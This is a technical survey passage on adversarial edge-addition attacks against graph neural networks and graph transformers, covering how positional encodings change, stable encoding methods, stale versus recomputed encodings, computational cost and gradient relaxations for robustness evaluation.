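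The attacker asks the model for its outputs $Z$ once and calculates the dominant eigenvector $u_1$ of $ZZ^\top$. This vector has one entry per node and follows the strongest pattern in the model's outputs, unlike the Laplacian eigenvectors that serve as positional encodings. The attack then links the new nodes, whose features are all zero, to the existing nodes with the weights

$$S_v = \Delta\, u_1 v^\top,$$

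where $v$ is any vector of length 1 with an entry for each new node. The budget $\Delta$ limits the overall size of the weights here, not the number of edges.

For a two-layer linear GCN, Kohli and Sikdar prove that this form is optimal if the attacker computes $u_1$ from $XW$, the evidence each node supplies before any message passing. Computing $XW$ requires the trained weights $W$. Their argument for using $Z$ instead is weaker, because they treat an upper bound on the change as the change itself. Support for the $Z$ version therefore comes from experiments, where it reduced the performance of several message-passing networks on node classification, graph classification and graph regression.

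*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pursues a similar aim by changing edges between existing nodes. It proposes Prob-PGD, which uses projected gradient descent to maximise the expected change in the outputs over many possible sets of features. The attack requires information about how the features of different nodes correlate, but no target node or class.

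Neither method suits an attack on one chosen node. Kohli and Sikdar note that their attack cannot control which nodes' outputs change, so the target's prediction may stay the same while others flip. Their attack also gives almost every existing node a weighted edge to the new nodes, and some weights can be negative. Social networks and citation graphs have no such edges. Kohli and Sikdar point out that filtering the model's input could prevent the worst effects.

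## What one added edge changes in the positional encodings

All the attacks described so far need the victim model's output on a changed graph. For a GCN, the attacker adds the new edge to the adjacency matrix and reruns the network. Most graph transformers also need new positional encodings, because the old ones describe the graph without the new edge.

### Two routes from an edge to the prediction

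Write the victim as $f(A, \psi(A))$. The first argument stands for the layers that use edges directly, and $\psi(A)$ stands for the encodings. If $A'$ is the graph with the new edge, the change in the output has two parts:

$$f(A',\psi(A')) - f(A,\psi(A)) = \underbrace{f(A',\psi(A)) - f(A,\psi(A))}_{\text{through the layers}} + \underbrace{f(A',\psi(A')) - f(A',\psi(A))}_{\text{through the encodings}}.$$

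Polynormer has no encodings, so the second part is zero. In a Graphormer without edge features, the first part is zero, because edges affect the prediction only through degrees and distances. The other three models, SAN, GPS and GRIT, have both parts.

The routes also differ in range. The message-passing network in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) has 16 layers and no global encodings, so its predictions for a node depend only on the graph within about 16 steps of that node. The two transformers in the same comparison use random-walk probabilities and a shortest-path bias, and their predictions can depend on parts of the graph at any distance.

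### Adding the edge 1-5 to the example graph

In the six-node graph, the edge 1-5 links the target to the far triangle. It changes the node encodings as follows:

| Node | Degree | Return after 2 steps | Return after 3 steps | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 3 | 0.417 → 0.389 | 0.167 → 0.111 | 0.445 → 0.354 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.417 → 0.333 | 0.167 → 0.111 | 0.445 → 0.500 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.444 → 0.389 | 0.167 → 0.111 | 0.322 → 0.354 |
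| 4 | 3 | 0.444 → 0.389 | 0.167 → 0.111 | −0.322 → −0.354 |
| 5 | 2 → 3 | 0.417 → 0.389 | 0.167 → 0.111 | −0.445 → −0.354 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.417 → 0.333 | 0.167 → 0.111 | −0.445 → −0.500 |

The degree column is the only one that stays the same for the four nodes the edge doesn't touch. Graphormer now gives nodes 1 and 5 the vector it learned for degree 3, which it already gives to nodes 3 and 4.

The added edge changes the shortest-path distance for three of the 15 node pairs. The distance between nodes 1 and 5 falls from 3 to 1, and the distance between nodes 1 and 6 falls from 3 to 2. The distance between nodes 2 and 5 also falls from 3 to 2, although node 2 has no new edge.

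A one-layer transformer shows how this affects a prediction. As in the earlier example, suppose the attention bias falls by $\ln 2$ with every step and the features give equal raw attention scores. A node's score is the weighted average of all the features. Before the attack, node 1 puts a total weight of 0.40 on nodes 2 and 3 and 0.20 on nodes 4, 5 and 6, so its score is 0.20. With the edge 1-5, both totals are 0.33 and the score is zero. Node 2's score also falls, from 0.40 to 0.33.

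Adding edge 1-4, 1-5 or 1-6 brings the transformer's score to zero, whereas 1-4 was clearly the weakest choice against the GCN. An attacker who uses a GCN as a surrogate would therefore rank these edges by differences that don't affect the transformer's score.

The random-walk probabilities change because a walker at node 1 now has three edges to choose from. The return probability falls more for node 2 than for node 1, because a walker who steps from node 2 to node 1 now comes straight back a third of the time instead of half. The list for the pair 1 and 5 changes from 0, 0, 0, 1/18 to 0, 1/3, 0, 7/27.

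In a larger graph, these changes stay close to the new edge. A random walk that returns to its start after $k$ steps can't have gone more than $k/2$ steps away, so the return probability changes only at nodes within that distance of one of the edge's ends. For walks of up to three steps, those nodes are the two ends and their neighbours, or around 11 of the 2,810 nodes in Cora-ML for a target of degree 3. Longer walks spread the effect further, and Foth and colleagues set GRIT's maximum walk length to between 4 and 9 steps, depending on the dataset.

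Laplacian eigenvectors have no such limit. Adding the edge changes the eigenvalues from 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.629 to 0, 0.423, 1, 1.333, 1.577 and 1.667. The repeated eigenvalue 1.5 splits into 1.333 and 1.577. The second eigenvalue roughly doubles because the triangles are now better connected. When this eigenvalue is written as a sum over edges, the one original edge between the triangles contributes 0.138 of the 0.205, and after the addition the two edges between them contribute 0.333 of the 0.423.

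SAN also takes the eigenvalues as input, so an added edge changes the input at every node in the graph. Even the first eigenvector changes at every node, because its entry for a node of degree $d$ is $\sqrt{d/2m}$, where $m$ is the number of edges in the graph. In a large graph, one more edge changes these entries very little.

In the second eigenvector, node 1 moves towards the other triangle and node 2 moves away from it. These movements matter most when the eigenvectors separate the classes. *Learning Laplacian Positional Encodings for Heterophilous Graphs* (Ito, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result for random graphs with $k$ groups. If nodes link mostly within their own group and no degree is too low, the eigenvectors of the smallest eigenvalues recover the groups with few errors. If nodes link mostly to other groups, the paper proves that the eigenvectors of the largest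 eigenvalues recover the groups instead.

In a homophilous graph, adding an edge between the target and a node of another class should therefore often push the target in the same direction through both routes. In a graph where linked nodes usually differ in class, the eigenvectors that most models keep carry little information about class, so changing them should help an attacker less.

### Signs and bases

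Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, a program may return either 0.354 or −0.354 as the entry for node 1 after the attacker adds the edge 1-5. The clean value is 0.445, so the edge moved the node by 0.09, but the change appears to be 0.80 if the program returns −0.354. A model that keeps ten eigenvectors can receive any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sign patterns for the same graph.

Repeated eigenvalues leave even more choice. For the eigenvalue 1.5 of the clean example graph, one valid pair of eigenvectors is

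$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1,-1,0,0,0,0) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(0,0,0,0,1,-1),$$

and another is

$$\tfrac12(1,-1,0,0,1,-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,0,0,-1,1).$$

Node 1 has the coordinates 0.707 and 0 in the first pair, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Adding the edge 1-5 with a very small weight splits the eigenvalue, and only vectors close to the second pair remain valid. If the program returned the first pair for the clean graph, the coordinates jump, however small the weight is. Foth and colleagues make the same point with the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, where an arbitrarily small change to one diagonal entry forces a different choice of eigenvectors.

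They describe repeated eigenvalues as rare in practice, but this depends on the graph. *Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a disconnected graph has the eigenvalue 0 several times and that symmetric graphs often have repeated eigenvalues. Leaves, which are nodes with a single edge, are a common source. If $r$ leaves are attached to the same node, they produce $r-1$ copies of the eigenvalue 1. The retweet trees that Foth and colleagues attack are likely to contain many such leaves, since many users retweet a post without being retweeted themselves.

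An attacker who ignores the arbitrary sign of eigenvectors can mistake a sign flip for an effect of the added edge. Suppose the margin falls below zero on the changed graph only because the program returned one eigenvector with the opposite sign. Flipping that sign on the clean graph might also have changed the prediction. If so, the model has a real weakness, but the edge did not cause it, and another version of the software might not reproduce the result.

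One easy check is to choose the sign of each new eigenvector so that its dot product with the corresponding clean eigenvector is positive, which gives 0.988 for the second eigenvector in the example. Another is to evaluate both graphs under many random sign patterns and compare how often the model is wrong on each.

When eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, the attacker has to align their eigenvectors as a group. Wang and colleagues rotate one set of encodings to match the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining distance. This removes arbitrary differences but can also hide real ones. For example, a rotation can undo a swap of the second and third eigenvectors, even though the swap gives very different inputs to a model that reads each coordinate separately.

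### How far the eigenvectors can move

The eigengap is the distance between neighbouring eigenvalues. The Davis-Kahan theorem uses it to limit how far an eigenvector can move. In a common form, for an eigenvector $v_i$ of $L$ and the corresponding $v_i'$ of the changed matrix $L'$,

$$\min\left(\|v_i - v_i'\|,\ \|v_i + v_i'\|\right) \leq \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\|L' - L\|}{g_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the distance from $\lambda_i$ to the nearest other eigenvalue of $L$, and $\|L'-L\|$ is the largest factor by which the difference of the two matrices stretches a vector. The minimum on the left takes care of the arbitrary sign.

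For the second eigenvector of the example graph, $g_2 = 0.205$ and $\|L'-L\| = 0.371$, so the theorem's upper limit on how far the eigenvector can move is 5.1. This limit is uninformative because two unit vectors can't be more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart once their signs are matched. The eigenvector moves by 0.16.

*Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (Kanatsoulis, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the theorem that a small change to the graph can change the encodings by an arbitrarily large amount. That is too strong, because eigenvectors have a fixed length, so the encodings can differ only by a limited amount. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a small gap allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one.

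Wang and colleagues prove that large movements can happen. Take a matrix without repeated eigenvalues and use its first $p$ eigenvectors as encodings. For any sufficiently small size of change, some change $\Delta L$ of that size moves the encodings, even after the best choice of signs, by at least about

$$0.99 \cdot \max_{1 \leq i \leq p} \frac{1}{\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i} \cdot \|\Delta L\|_F,$$

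where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A single narrow gap among the first $p+1$ eigenvalues is enough to make the encodings unstable. Narrow gaps are hard to avoid in large graphs. All eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so the average gap in a graph the size of Cora-ML is at most 0.0007.

The result shows that a harmful change to the matrix exists, but that change need not correspond to adding an edge, so it doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the gap by adding one. Adding an edge is also a large change. Linking two nodes of degree 3 creates a new entry of size 0.25 in the normalised Laplacian, whatever the size of the graph. The attacker has to try the available edges to find out how much each one changes the encodings.

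#### PEG

When two eigenvalues are close, their eigenvectors mostly rotate within the plane that they span, and the plane itself hardly moves. Wang and colleagues use this to get a better limit. For the first $p$ eigenvectors taken together, and after the best rotation, the movement is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\lambda_{p+1} - \lambda_p}\,\min\left(\sqrt{p}\,\|L'-L\|,\ \|L'-L\|_F\right).$$

The only gap that matters now is the one at the cut-off, in whichever of the two graphs it is wider. In the example graph with $p = 2$, this gap is 0.962 and the limit on the movement is 1.54, where the largest possible value is 2. The actual movement is 0.18.

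Their network layer, PEG, is a GCN layer that multiplies the weight of each edge by $\phi(\|Z_u - Z_v\|)$, where $Z_u$ is the encoding of node $u$ and $\phi$ is a small trained network. Rotating all the encodings doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the output. Wang and colleagues prove that the output changes at most in proportion to the change in the graph, by a factor that grows as the gap at the cut-off narrows. They suggest choosing $p$ with this gap in mind.

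On Twitch-PT, a real social network without repeated eigenvalues, the eigenvalue gap at the cut-off was usually more than ten times as wide as the narrowest gap below it. Wang and colleagues tested PEG on predicting missing links but did not attack it.

#### SPE

PEG is stable because it ignores which eigenvalue each eigenvector belongs to, but Huang and colleagues argue that this discards useful information. They attribute the instability of some other methods to a "hard partition", which groups eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues and processes each group separately. In the example graph, adding the edge 1-5 splits a group of two eigenvectors into two groups of one, so such a model would switch to processing each eigenvector with a different network.

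Their method, SPE (stable and expressive positional encodings), gives each eigenvector a weight that depends smoothly on the eigenvalues. It computes

$$\mathrm{SPE}(V,\lambda) = \rho\left(V \mathrm{diag}(\phi_1(\lambda))V^\top,\ \ldots,\ V\mathrm{diag}(\phi_m(\lambda))V^\top\right),$$

where $V$ holds the first $d$ eigenvectors and $\rho$ and the $\phi_\ell$ are trained networks. A sign flip has no effect, because it changes both $V$ and $V^\top$ and cancels out. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue get the same weight, so rotating them has no effect either. If two eigenvalues are merely close, the weights are close as well, and a swap changes little.

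Huang and colleagues prove that the encodings move by at most

$$(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,d^{5/4}\sqrt{\delta} + \left(\alpha_2\frac{d}{\gamma} + \alpha_3\right)\delta, \qquad \delta = \|L - L'\|_F,$$

where $\gamma = \lambda_{d+1} - \lambda_d$ and the constants $\alpha$ depend on how steeply the trained networks can respond to their inputs. The dependence on $\gamma$ disappears if the model uses all $n$ eigenvectors. The square root makes the limit weak for small changes, since halving $\delta$ reduces that term by only 29%.

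#### PEARL

Kanatsoulis and colleagues avoid eigenvectors altogether. Their method, PEARL, gives the nodes random numbers as features, runs a message-passing network on the graph, repeats this with new random numbers and averages the outputs. In their experience, 10 to 100 repetitions are usually enough. For a network with $L$ layers on a graph with $N$ nodes, each column of the encodings moves by at most about

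$$\left(1 + 8\sqrt{N}\right) L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change to the matrix that passes the messages. This expression contains no eigengap, but it grows with the graph. For Cora-ML and the nine layers that Kanatsoulis and colleagues use, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about 3,800. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the limit is over 900, while the assumptions behind it keep the length of a column to about 53. It therefore rules out nothing for a single edge between two nodes of low degree. Kanatsoulis and colleagues suggest dividing the encodings by $\sqrt{N} \cdot L$, but the next layer could learn to scale them up again.

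PEG, SPE and PEARL thus remove discontinuities, so an attacker can no longer change a prediction merely by rotating two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. None of the three proofs shows that a prediction stays the same after one edge is added. That would also require a limit on how much the rest of the model responds to changes in the encodings, and the edge could still affect the prediction through the model's layers.

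#### Distances and random walks

Wang and colleagues note that distance and random-walk encodings don't have this instability, since computing them involves no eigenvectors. One edge can still change them a great deal. For example, linking the two ends of a path of 100 nodes shortens the distance between 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs of nodes, with the largest drop being from 99 to 1.

Models often limit the damage by treating all long distances alike. Foth and colleagues set the maximum distance for Graphormer to between 4 and 10. If the model treats all distances of 10 or more as the same, only 45 pairs on the path appear to change.

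### Stale and recomputed encodings

Stale encodings come from the clean graph, and recomputed encodings come from the changed one. An attacker can use them in three ways:

| Attacker | Encodings while choosing edges | Encodings in the final check | Error if the victim recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps stale encodings | stale | stale | robustness may look too high or too low |
| Recomputes only for the check | stale, or a surrogate without any | recomputed | robustness looks too high |
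| Recomputes throughout | recomputed | recomputed | robustness looks too high if the search misses better edges |

Keeping the encodings stale during an attack matches a pipeline that computes them once and stores them. For example, a social platform with one permanent graph might refresh its encodings every week but use the current edges in its message-passing layers. An edge added between refreshes then affects the model's output only through those layers, so a test with stale encodings measures its effect correctly. This result holds only until the next refresh, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to succeed with both stale and recomputed encodings.

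Both attackers who recompute the encodings match a pipeline that receives a new graph with every request, such as the retweets of a new article. Only the attacker who recomputes throughout is fully adaptive. The attacker who recomputes only for the final check runs a kind of transfer attack. If the attack succeeds in the check, it also succeeds against the deployed model, but the search may have missed edges whose main effect is through the encodings. Foth and colleagues use such an attack as a baseline, choosing the edges with a GCN and applying them to the transformers.

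Researchers can easily test with stale encodings by accident. Foth and colleagues note that developers usually compute encodings during preprocessing, because this is among the most computationally intensive parts of many graph transformers. If the attack code changes the adjacency matrix afterward, the model keeps receiving the old encodings.

The error is most obvious for a Graphormer without edge features. With stale encodings, added edges don't change its output, so the model appears perfectly robust at every budget. The same happens with the distance-based transformer above, whose score for node 1 stays at 0.20 whatever edges the attacker adds. With recomputed distances, adding edges 1-5 and 1-6 together lowers the score to −0.08.

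Models with both routes can mislead in either direction. Take a model whose score for class A is the GCN score of node 1 plus the node's entry in the second eigenvector, with signs aligned to the clean graph:

| Edge added | Clean score | Score with stale encodings | Score with recomputed encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-5 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2-5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

If class B has a constant score of 0.5, adding edge 1-5 appears to fail in the stale test but succeeds against a model that recomputes the encodings. If the constant score is 0.8, adding edge 2-5 appears to succeed in the stale test but fails against the recomputing model. Edge 2-5 lowers the GCN score, but it also moves node 1 deeper into its own side of the eigenvector, because node 2 is now the one linked to the other triangle.

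Conversely, if the deployed model uses stored encodings, a test that recomputes them can overstate the attack by counting effects that won't occur until the next refresh. Anyone reporting a robustness figure for a graph transformer should therefore state when the model computes its encodings.

### What recomputing costs

Nettack's quick update doesn't work against a graph transformer, because attention isn't limited to nodes within two hops. Recomputing the positional encodings adds to the problem, because it changes the inputs of distant nodes too.

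An exhaustive greedy search must therefore recompute the encodings and rerun the model for every candidate edge, about $n$ times per added edge. Adding five edges to a Cora-ML paper would take about 14,000 of these rounds, or nearly four hours at one second per round.

The cost of a round depends on the encoding. These are rough counts for Cora-ML, leaving out constant factors:

| Encoding | Operations to recompute it from scratch | Shortcut for one added edge |
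|---|---|---|
| Degree | 16,000 | add 1 at both ends |
| Shortest-path distance | 30 million | exact formula for each pair |
| Random walks of up to 3 steps | 90 million | update only walks that pass an end of the edge |
| All Laplacian eigenvectors | 22 billion | approximations |

The shortcut for distances works because an added edge can only create new paths, never destroy old ones. If $s(i,j)$ is the old distance and the attacker links the target $t$ to $w$, the new distance is

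$$s'(i,j) = \min\{\,s(i,j),\ \ s(i,t) + 1 + s(w,j),\ \ s(i,w) + 1 + s(t,j)\,\}.$$

For nodes 2 and 5 in the example, this gives $\min\{3,\ 1+1+0,\ 3+1+3\} = 2$. Deleting an edge has no equally simple formula, so distances are easier to update in an attack that only adds edges.

Sources differ on how much computation a few eigenvectors need. Kanatsoulis and colleagues say it is proportional to $n^3$ for the eight smallest eigenvalues and to $n$ for the eight largest. Foth and colleagues treat $n^3$ as the worst case and expect faster computation when a model keeps only 10 to 20 eigenvectors. The second view is more convincing for the normalised Laplacian, because its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest eigenvalues of $2I - L$, so the same iterative methods work at both ends. These methods repeatedly multiply a vector by the matrix, and each product takes about 16,000 multiplications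 in Cora-ML. Small eigengaps also make the encodings slow to compute, because the methods then need many repetitions.

Encodings that use the whole spectrum take the most computation, for the attacker as well as the developer. These include SPE with all eigenvectors and the encodings that Ito and colleagues propose for graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class. PEARL needs only message passing, so an attacker can recompute its encodings with about as little computation as the model's owner needs.

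Even with faster encodings, an exhaustive search must still run the model for every candidate edge. With full attention, each run calculates a score for every pair of nodes, or 7.9 million scores per attention head and layer on Cora-ML. Foth and colleagues add that the encodings of many changed graphs are hard to compute in parallel.

An attacker can still search exhaustively on small graphs. The graphs in CLUSTER have 117 nodes on average, so adding five edges to a target takes fewer than 600 rounds, and each round is quick. Most graph transformers are limited to graphs of this kind because attention takes so much computation, so an attacker can often recompute everything for every candidate edge. For larger graphs or budgets, gradient attacks scale better because one round scores many candidates at once. Foth and colleagues run theirs for 125 steps and then test 20 sampled graphs, whatever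 the budget, but their method only works with encodings that accept fractional edges.

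## How an attacker gets gradients through recomputed encodings

PR-BCD can attack any differentiable model without modification, so *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) calls it "natively adaptive" for such models. But most graph transformers are not differentiable with respect to their edges. For example, Graphormer has one learned vector for degree 2 and another for degree 3, but none for degree 2.4, which is the degree of a node with two edges after the attacker adds a third with weight 0.4.

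Foth and colleagues solve this with a relaxed model, a copy of the victim that keeps the same trained weights but replaces every component that needs whole edges with one that also accepts fractional edges. The attacker searches for edges on the relaxed model and then tests them on the victim. Below, $p$ is the weight of a new edge, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

### Three principles

Foth and colleagues set three requirements for a relaxed model $\tilde f$ of a victim $f$:

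- **Agreement.** On every graph with only whole edges, $\tilde f(A) = f(A)$. Otherwise the attacker optimises against a different model from the one under attack.
- **Continuity.** As edge weights move between 0 and 1, the output changes without jumps, and it has a gradient almost everywhere.
- **Efficiency.** The relaxation adds little running time or memory.

"Almost everywhere" permits kinks. The ReLU function has one at zero, and developers train networks full of ReLUs by gradient descent without trouble.

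A relaxed model can satisfy all three principles and still give the attacker no gradient over a wide range of edge weights, as happens with Graphormer's distances. ReLU similarly has zero gradient for negative inputs.

### Degrees and distances

For a fractional degree, the relaxed Graphormer mixes the vectors of the two nearest whole degrees:

$$\tilde z = \eta\, z_{d+1} + (1-\eta)\, z_d, \qquad d = \lfloor \deg \rfloor, \quad \eta = \deg - d.$$

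With the edge 1-5 at weight 0.4, nodes 1 and 5 both get $0.6\,z_2 + 0.4\,z_3$. The slope at $p=0$ is $z_3 - z_2$, which equals the change from adding the whole edge.

This gradient is accurate but not very useful for choosing which edge to add. The target's degree depends only on the sum of the new weights, so its degree vector changes in the same way whichever neighbour the attacker chooses. Candidates differ only in how their own degree vectors change and in how much the target's prediction depends on those vectors.

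Distances need a different treatment, because a path that uses an unlikely edge probably won't exist in the final graph. Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight $p$ the length $1/p$. A whole edge has length 1, and an absent one is infinitely long. (Their text prints $-\infty$ for an absent edge, but the sign must be positive, or every shortest path would run through missing edges.) If $r$ is the shortest-path distance with these lengths, the attention bias is

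$$\tilde b = \eta\, b_{s+1} + (1-\eta)\, b_s, \qquad s = \lfloor r \rfloor, \quad \eta = r - s.$$

The one-layer distance transformer from the example graph shows how this behaves. Its bias falls by $\ln 2$ with every step, and node 1 starts with a score of 0.20:

| Weight of edge 1-5 | Length of the edge | Distance from 1 to 5 | Attention bias | Score of node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | $b_3$ | 0.200 |
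| 0.33 | 3 | 3 | $b_3$ | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | half $b_2$, half $b_3$ | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | $b_2$ | 0.143 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 | two thirds $b_1$, one third $b_2$ | 0.054 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $b_1$ | 0 |

Nodes 1 and 5 are already linked by a path of length 3, so the new edge doesn't shorten any path until its length drops below 3. Up to $p = 1/3$, the shortest-path distances stay the same and the gradient is exactly zero.

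The same reasoning gives a general rule, deduced from the formula rather than from experiments. If the target and a candidate are $s$ steps apart, the new edge shortens no distance in the graph until its weight $p$ exceeds $1/s$. This threshold is highest for nearby candidates. For example, edge 1-4 has no effect on distances until its weight exceeds 1/2. The threshold is lower for distant candidates, but a Graphormer that treats all distances of $K$ or more alike is unaffected by the edge until $p$ exceeds $1/K$.

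This can stop projected gradient descent from working, because it starts with every weight at zero. In the one-layer transformer, all three candidate edges have a zero gradient at the start, so the attack never changes their weights, even though adding any one of them would bring the score down to zero. A full Graphormer also has degree vectors, which provide nonzero gradients at the start. But the attacker then makes its first choices by the edges' effect on degrees, and the gradient reflects an edge's effect on distances only after its weight has grown.

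If the budget limits the sum of the edge weights to $\Delta$, fewer than $s\Delta$ candidates at distance $s$ can have weights above $1/s$ at the same time. The graphs in the CLUSTER benchmark have about 117 nodes and, going by the budgets that Foth and colleagues list, about 2,000 edges. In such dense graphs, most unlinked pairs are probably two steps apart. An attacker with a budget of five would then get distance gradients for at most nine candidates at once.

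Deletions don't have this problem. Lowering an existing edge's weight from 1 lengthens the edge, so there is a gradient from the start if the edge lies on the only shortest path between two nodes. Foth and colleagues found that each of their relaxations, used alone, gave stronger attacks than random changes. But their attacks could also delete edges, so this doesn't show that the distance relaxation helps an attacker who can only add them.

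Other relaxations satisfy the same principles with a smaller flat region. For example, if an edge had length $1 - \ln p$, edge 1-5 would start to matter at $p = 0.14$ and edge 1-4 at 0.37. An attacker could also compute the distances with and without a whole edge and interpolate between the two biases. This gives a gradient from $p=0$ but requires a separate distance update for every candidate edge. Foth and colleagues leave open how to define and measure the best relaxation.

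### Random walks

An attacker can differentiate GRIT's encodings directly, because the matrix $M = D^{-1}A$ and its powers are smooth functions of the edge weights. So is $\log(1+\deg)$, the factor by which GRIT rescales its node vectors. For example, if the edge 1-5 has weight $p$, a random walker at node 1 takes it with probability $p/(2+p)$.

The gradient can still mislead. The probability that a walker returns to node 1 after two steps is

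$$\frac{5}{6(2+p)} + \frac{p^2}{(2+p)^2}.$$

The first term covers the old neighbours, and the second is the walk to node 5 and back. This probability is 0.417 without the edge and 0.389 with it, a drop of 0.028. Extrapolating from the slope at $p=0$ gives a drop of 0.208, more than seven times as much. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the probability falls to 0.373 at $p = 0.53$ and then rises, so the gradient changes sign there.

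The cause is the term with $p^2$, which also distorted the gradients of a GCN. An attacker that optimises a half-weighted edge therefore works with encodings that occur neither in the graph with the edge nor in the graph without it. This doesn't violate the principles, which don't require the relaxed model to stay between its two end points.

### Attention and gates

SAN treats linked and unlinked pairs separately, so a new edge moves a node abruptly from one group to the other. Foth and colleagues smooth the move by letting every node belong to both groups to some degree. In the attention over linked nodes they add $\log p_{ij}$ to each raw score:

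$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij} + \log p_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik} + \log p_{ik}}} = \frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$. The attention over unlinked nodes uses the same formula with $1 - p_{ij}$.

Adding $\log p$ to the raw score multiplies the node's weight by $p$, so an absent edge contributes nothing. Multiplying the raw score by $p$ would not work, because a score of zero still gives the node a weight of $e^0 = 1$.

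Suppose node 1's raw scores are equal and $\gamma = 0.1$, the value Foth and colleagues use on CLUSTER. Before the attack, node 5 is one of three unlinked nodes and gets 3% of node 1's attention. Adding the edge 1-5 makes it one of four linked nodes, counting node 1 itself, and raises its share to 23%. At $p = 0.5$, the relaxed model gives it 15%. Extrapolating from the slope at $p = 0$ gives 31% for a whole edge, which is too high but correctly shows an increase, and there is no flat region.

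The logarithm is minus infinity at $p=0$, and backpropagation multiplies zero by infinity there. Foth and colleagues therefore keep $p$ at or above $10^{-9}$.

Polynormer's local layers also use attention over neighbours, so the same formula relaxes them. Its global layers don't depend on the edges.

The version of GPS under attack contains a message-passing network in which a trained gate $\eta_{ij}$ controls how much node $i$ takes from neighbour $j$. The relaxation multiplies each gate by the edge weight:

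$$h_i' = h_i + \rho\left(W_1 h_i + \frac{\sum_j p_{ij}\,\eta_{ij} \odot W_2 h_j}{\sum_j p_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is an activation function, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold trained weights, and $\odot$ and the fraction work entry by entry. The weight has to appear in the denominator too. Otherwise an absent edge would still add its gate there and weaken the messages from the real neighbours. If all gates are equal, node 5's share of the messages to node 1 is $p/(2+p)$, which rises from zero to a third.

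Attacks that inject new nodes need one more relaxation, because a node that may or may not be part of the graph should not receive full attention. Foth and colleagues estimate the probability $q_i$ that node $i$ is connected to the graph by starting all nodes at 1 and repeating

$$q_i \leftarrow 1 - \prod_{j \neq i} \left(1 - p_{ij}\, q_j\right)$$

a few times. They then add $\log q_j$ to the global attention scores and weight each node by $q_j$ when they combine the nodes into a prediction for the whole graph. An attacker that only adds edges between existing nodes can skip this step.

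### First-order formulas for Laplacian encodings

The Laplacian also accepts fractional edges, since its entries are smooth functions of the edge weights. Its eigenvectors are harder to differentiate because their signs are arbitrary, their bases are arbitrary when eigenvalues repeat, and they are sensitive to small changes when eigenvalues are close. To avoid differentiating the eigendecomposition, Foth and colleagues decompose the clean Laplacian $L$ once and use the result to estimate how a change $\delta L = \tilde L - L$ moves each eigenvalue and eigenvector.

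The formulas come from perturbation theory. Bamieh (2020) derives them using only linear algebra in *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)*. For a symmetric matrix such as $L$, the derivation takes three steps.

1. Write the eigenvector equation for the changed matrix, $(L + \delta L)(u_k + \delta u_k) = (\lambda_k + \delta\lambda_k)(u_k + \delta u_k)$. Subtract $Lu_k = \lambda_k u_k$ and drop every product of two small changes. This leaves $L\,\delta u_k + \delta L\,u_k = \lambda_k\,\delta u_k + \delta\lambda_k\,u_k$.
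2. Multiply from the left by $u_k^\top$. The terms with $\delta u_k$ cancel, because $u_k^\top L = \lambda_k u_k^\top$.
3. Multiply instead by another eigenvector $u_i^\top$. The term with $\delta\lambda_k$ vanishes, because $u_i$ and $u_k$ are orthogonal, and what remains gives the part of $\delta u_k$ that points along $u_i$.

The results are

$$\delta\lambda_k \approx u_k^\top\,\delta L\,u_k, \qquad \delta u_k \approx \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{u_i^\top\,\delta L\,u_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_i}\,u_i.$$

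Both are simple functions of $\delta L$, so an attacker can easily backpropagate through them. They also keep the sign of the clean eigenvector, so no sign can flip during the attack. A directed graph's matrix need not be symmetric, so an attacker would need the more general version with separate left and right eigenvectors, which *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019) presents.

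For the edge 1-5 at full weight, the estimates are close to the exact eigenvalues:

| Clean eigenvalue | First-order estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.205 | 0.452 | 0.423 |
| 1.167 | 1.082 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.242 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 1.575 | 1.577 |
| 1.629 | 1.639 | 1.667 |

The estimate of the second eigenvector is even more accurate. Its entries for nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.367, 0.500 and 0.355, against exact values of 0.354, 0.500 and 0.354. When the score for node 1 is a GCN score plus the node's entry in this eigenvector, the relaxed model gives 0.49 with the edge 1-5 and the victim model gives 0.48, whereas stale encodings gave 0.57.

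The estimates are this accurate partly because Foth and colleagues approximate only the decomposition and calculate $\delta L$ exactly, including the increase in both nodes' degrees. Extrapolating from the slope at $p=0$, which ignores how the degrees grow as $p$ increases, would give a second eigenvalue of 0.560.

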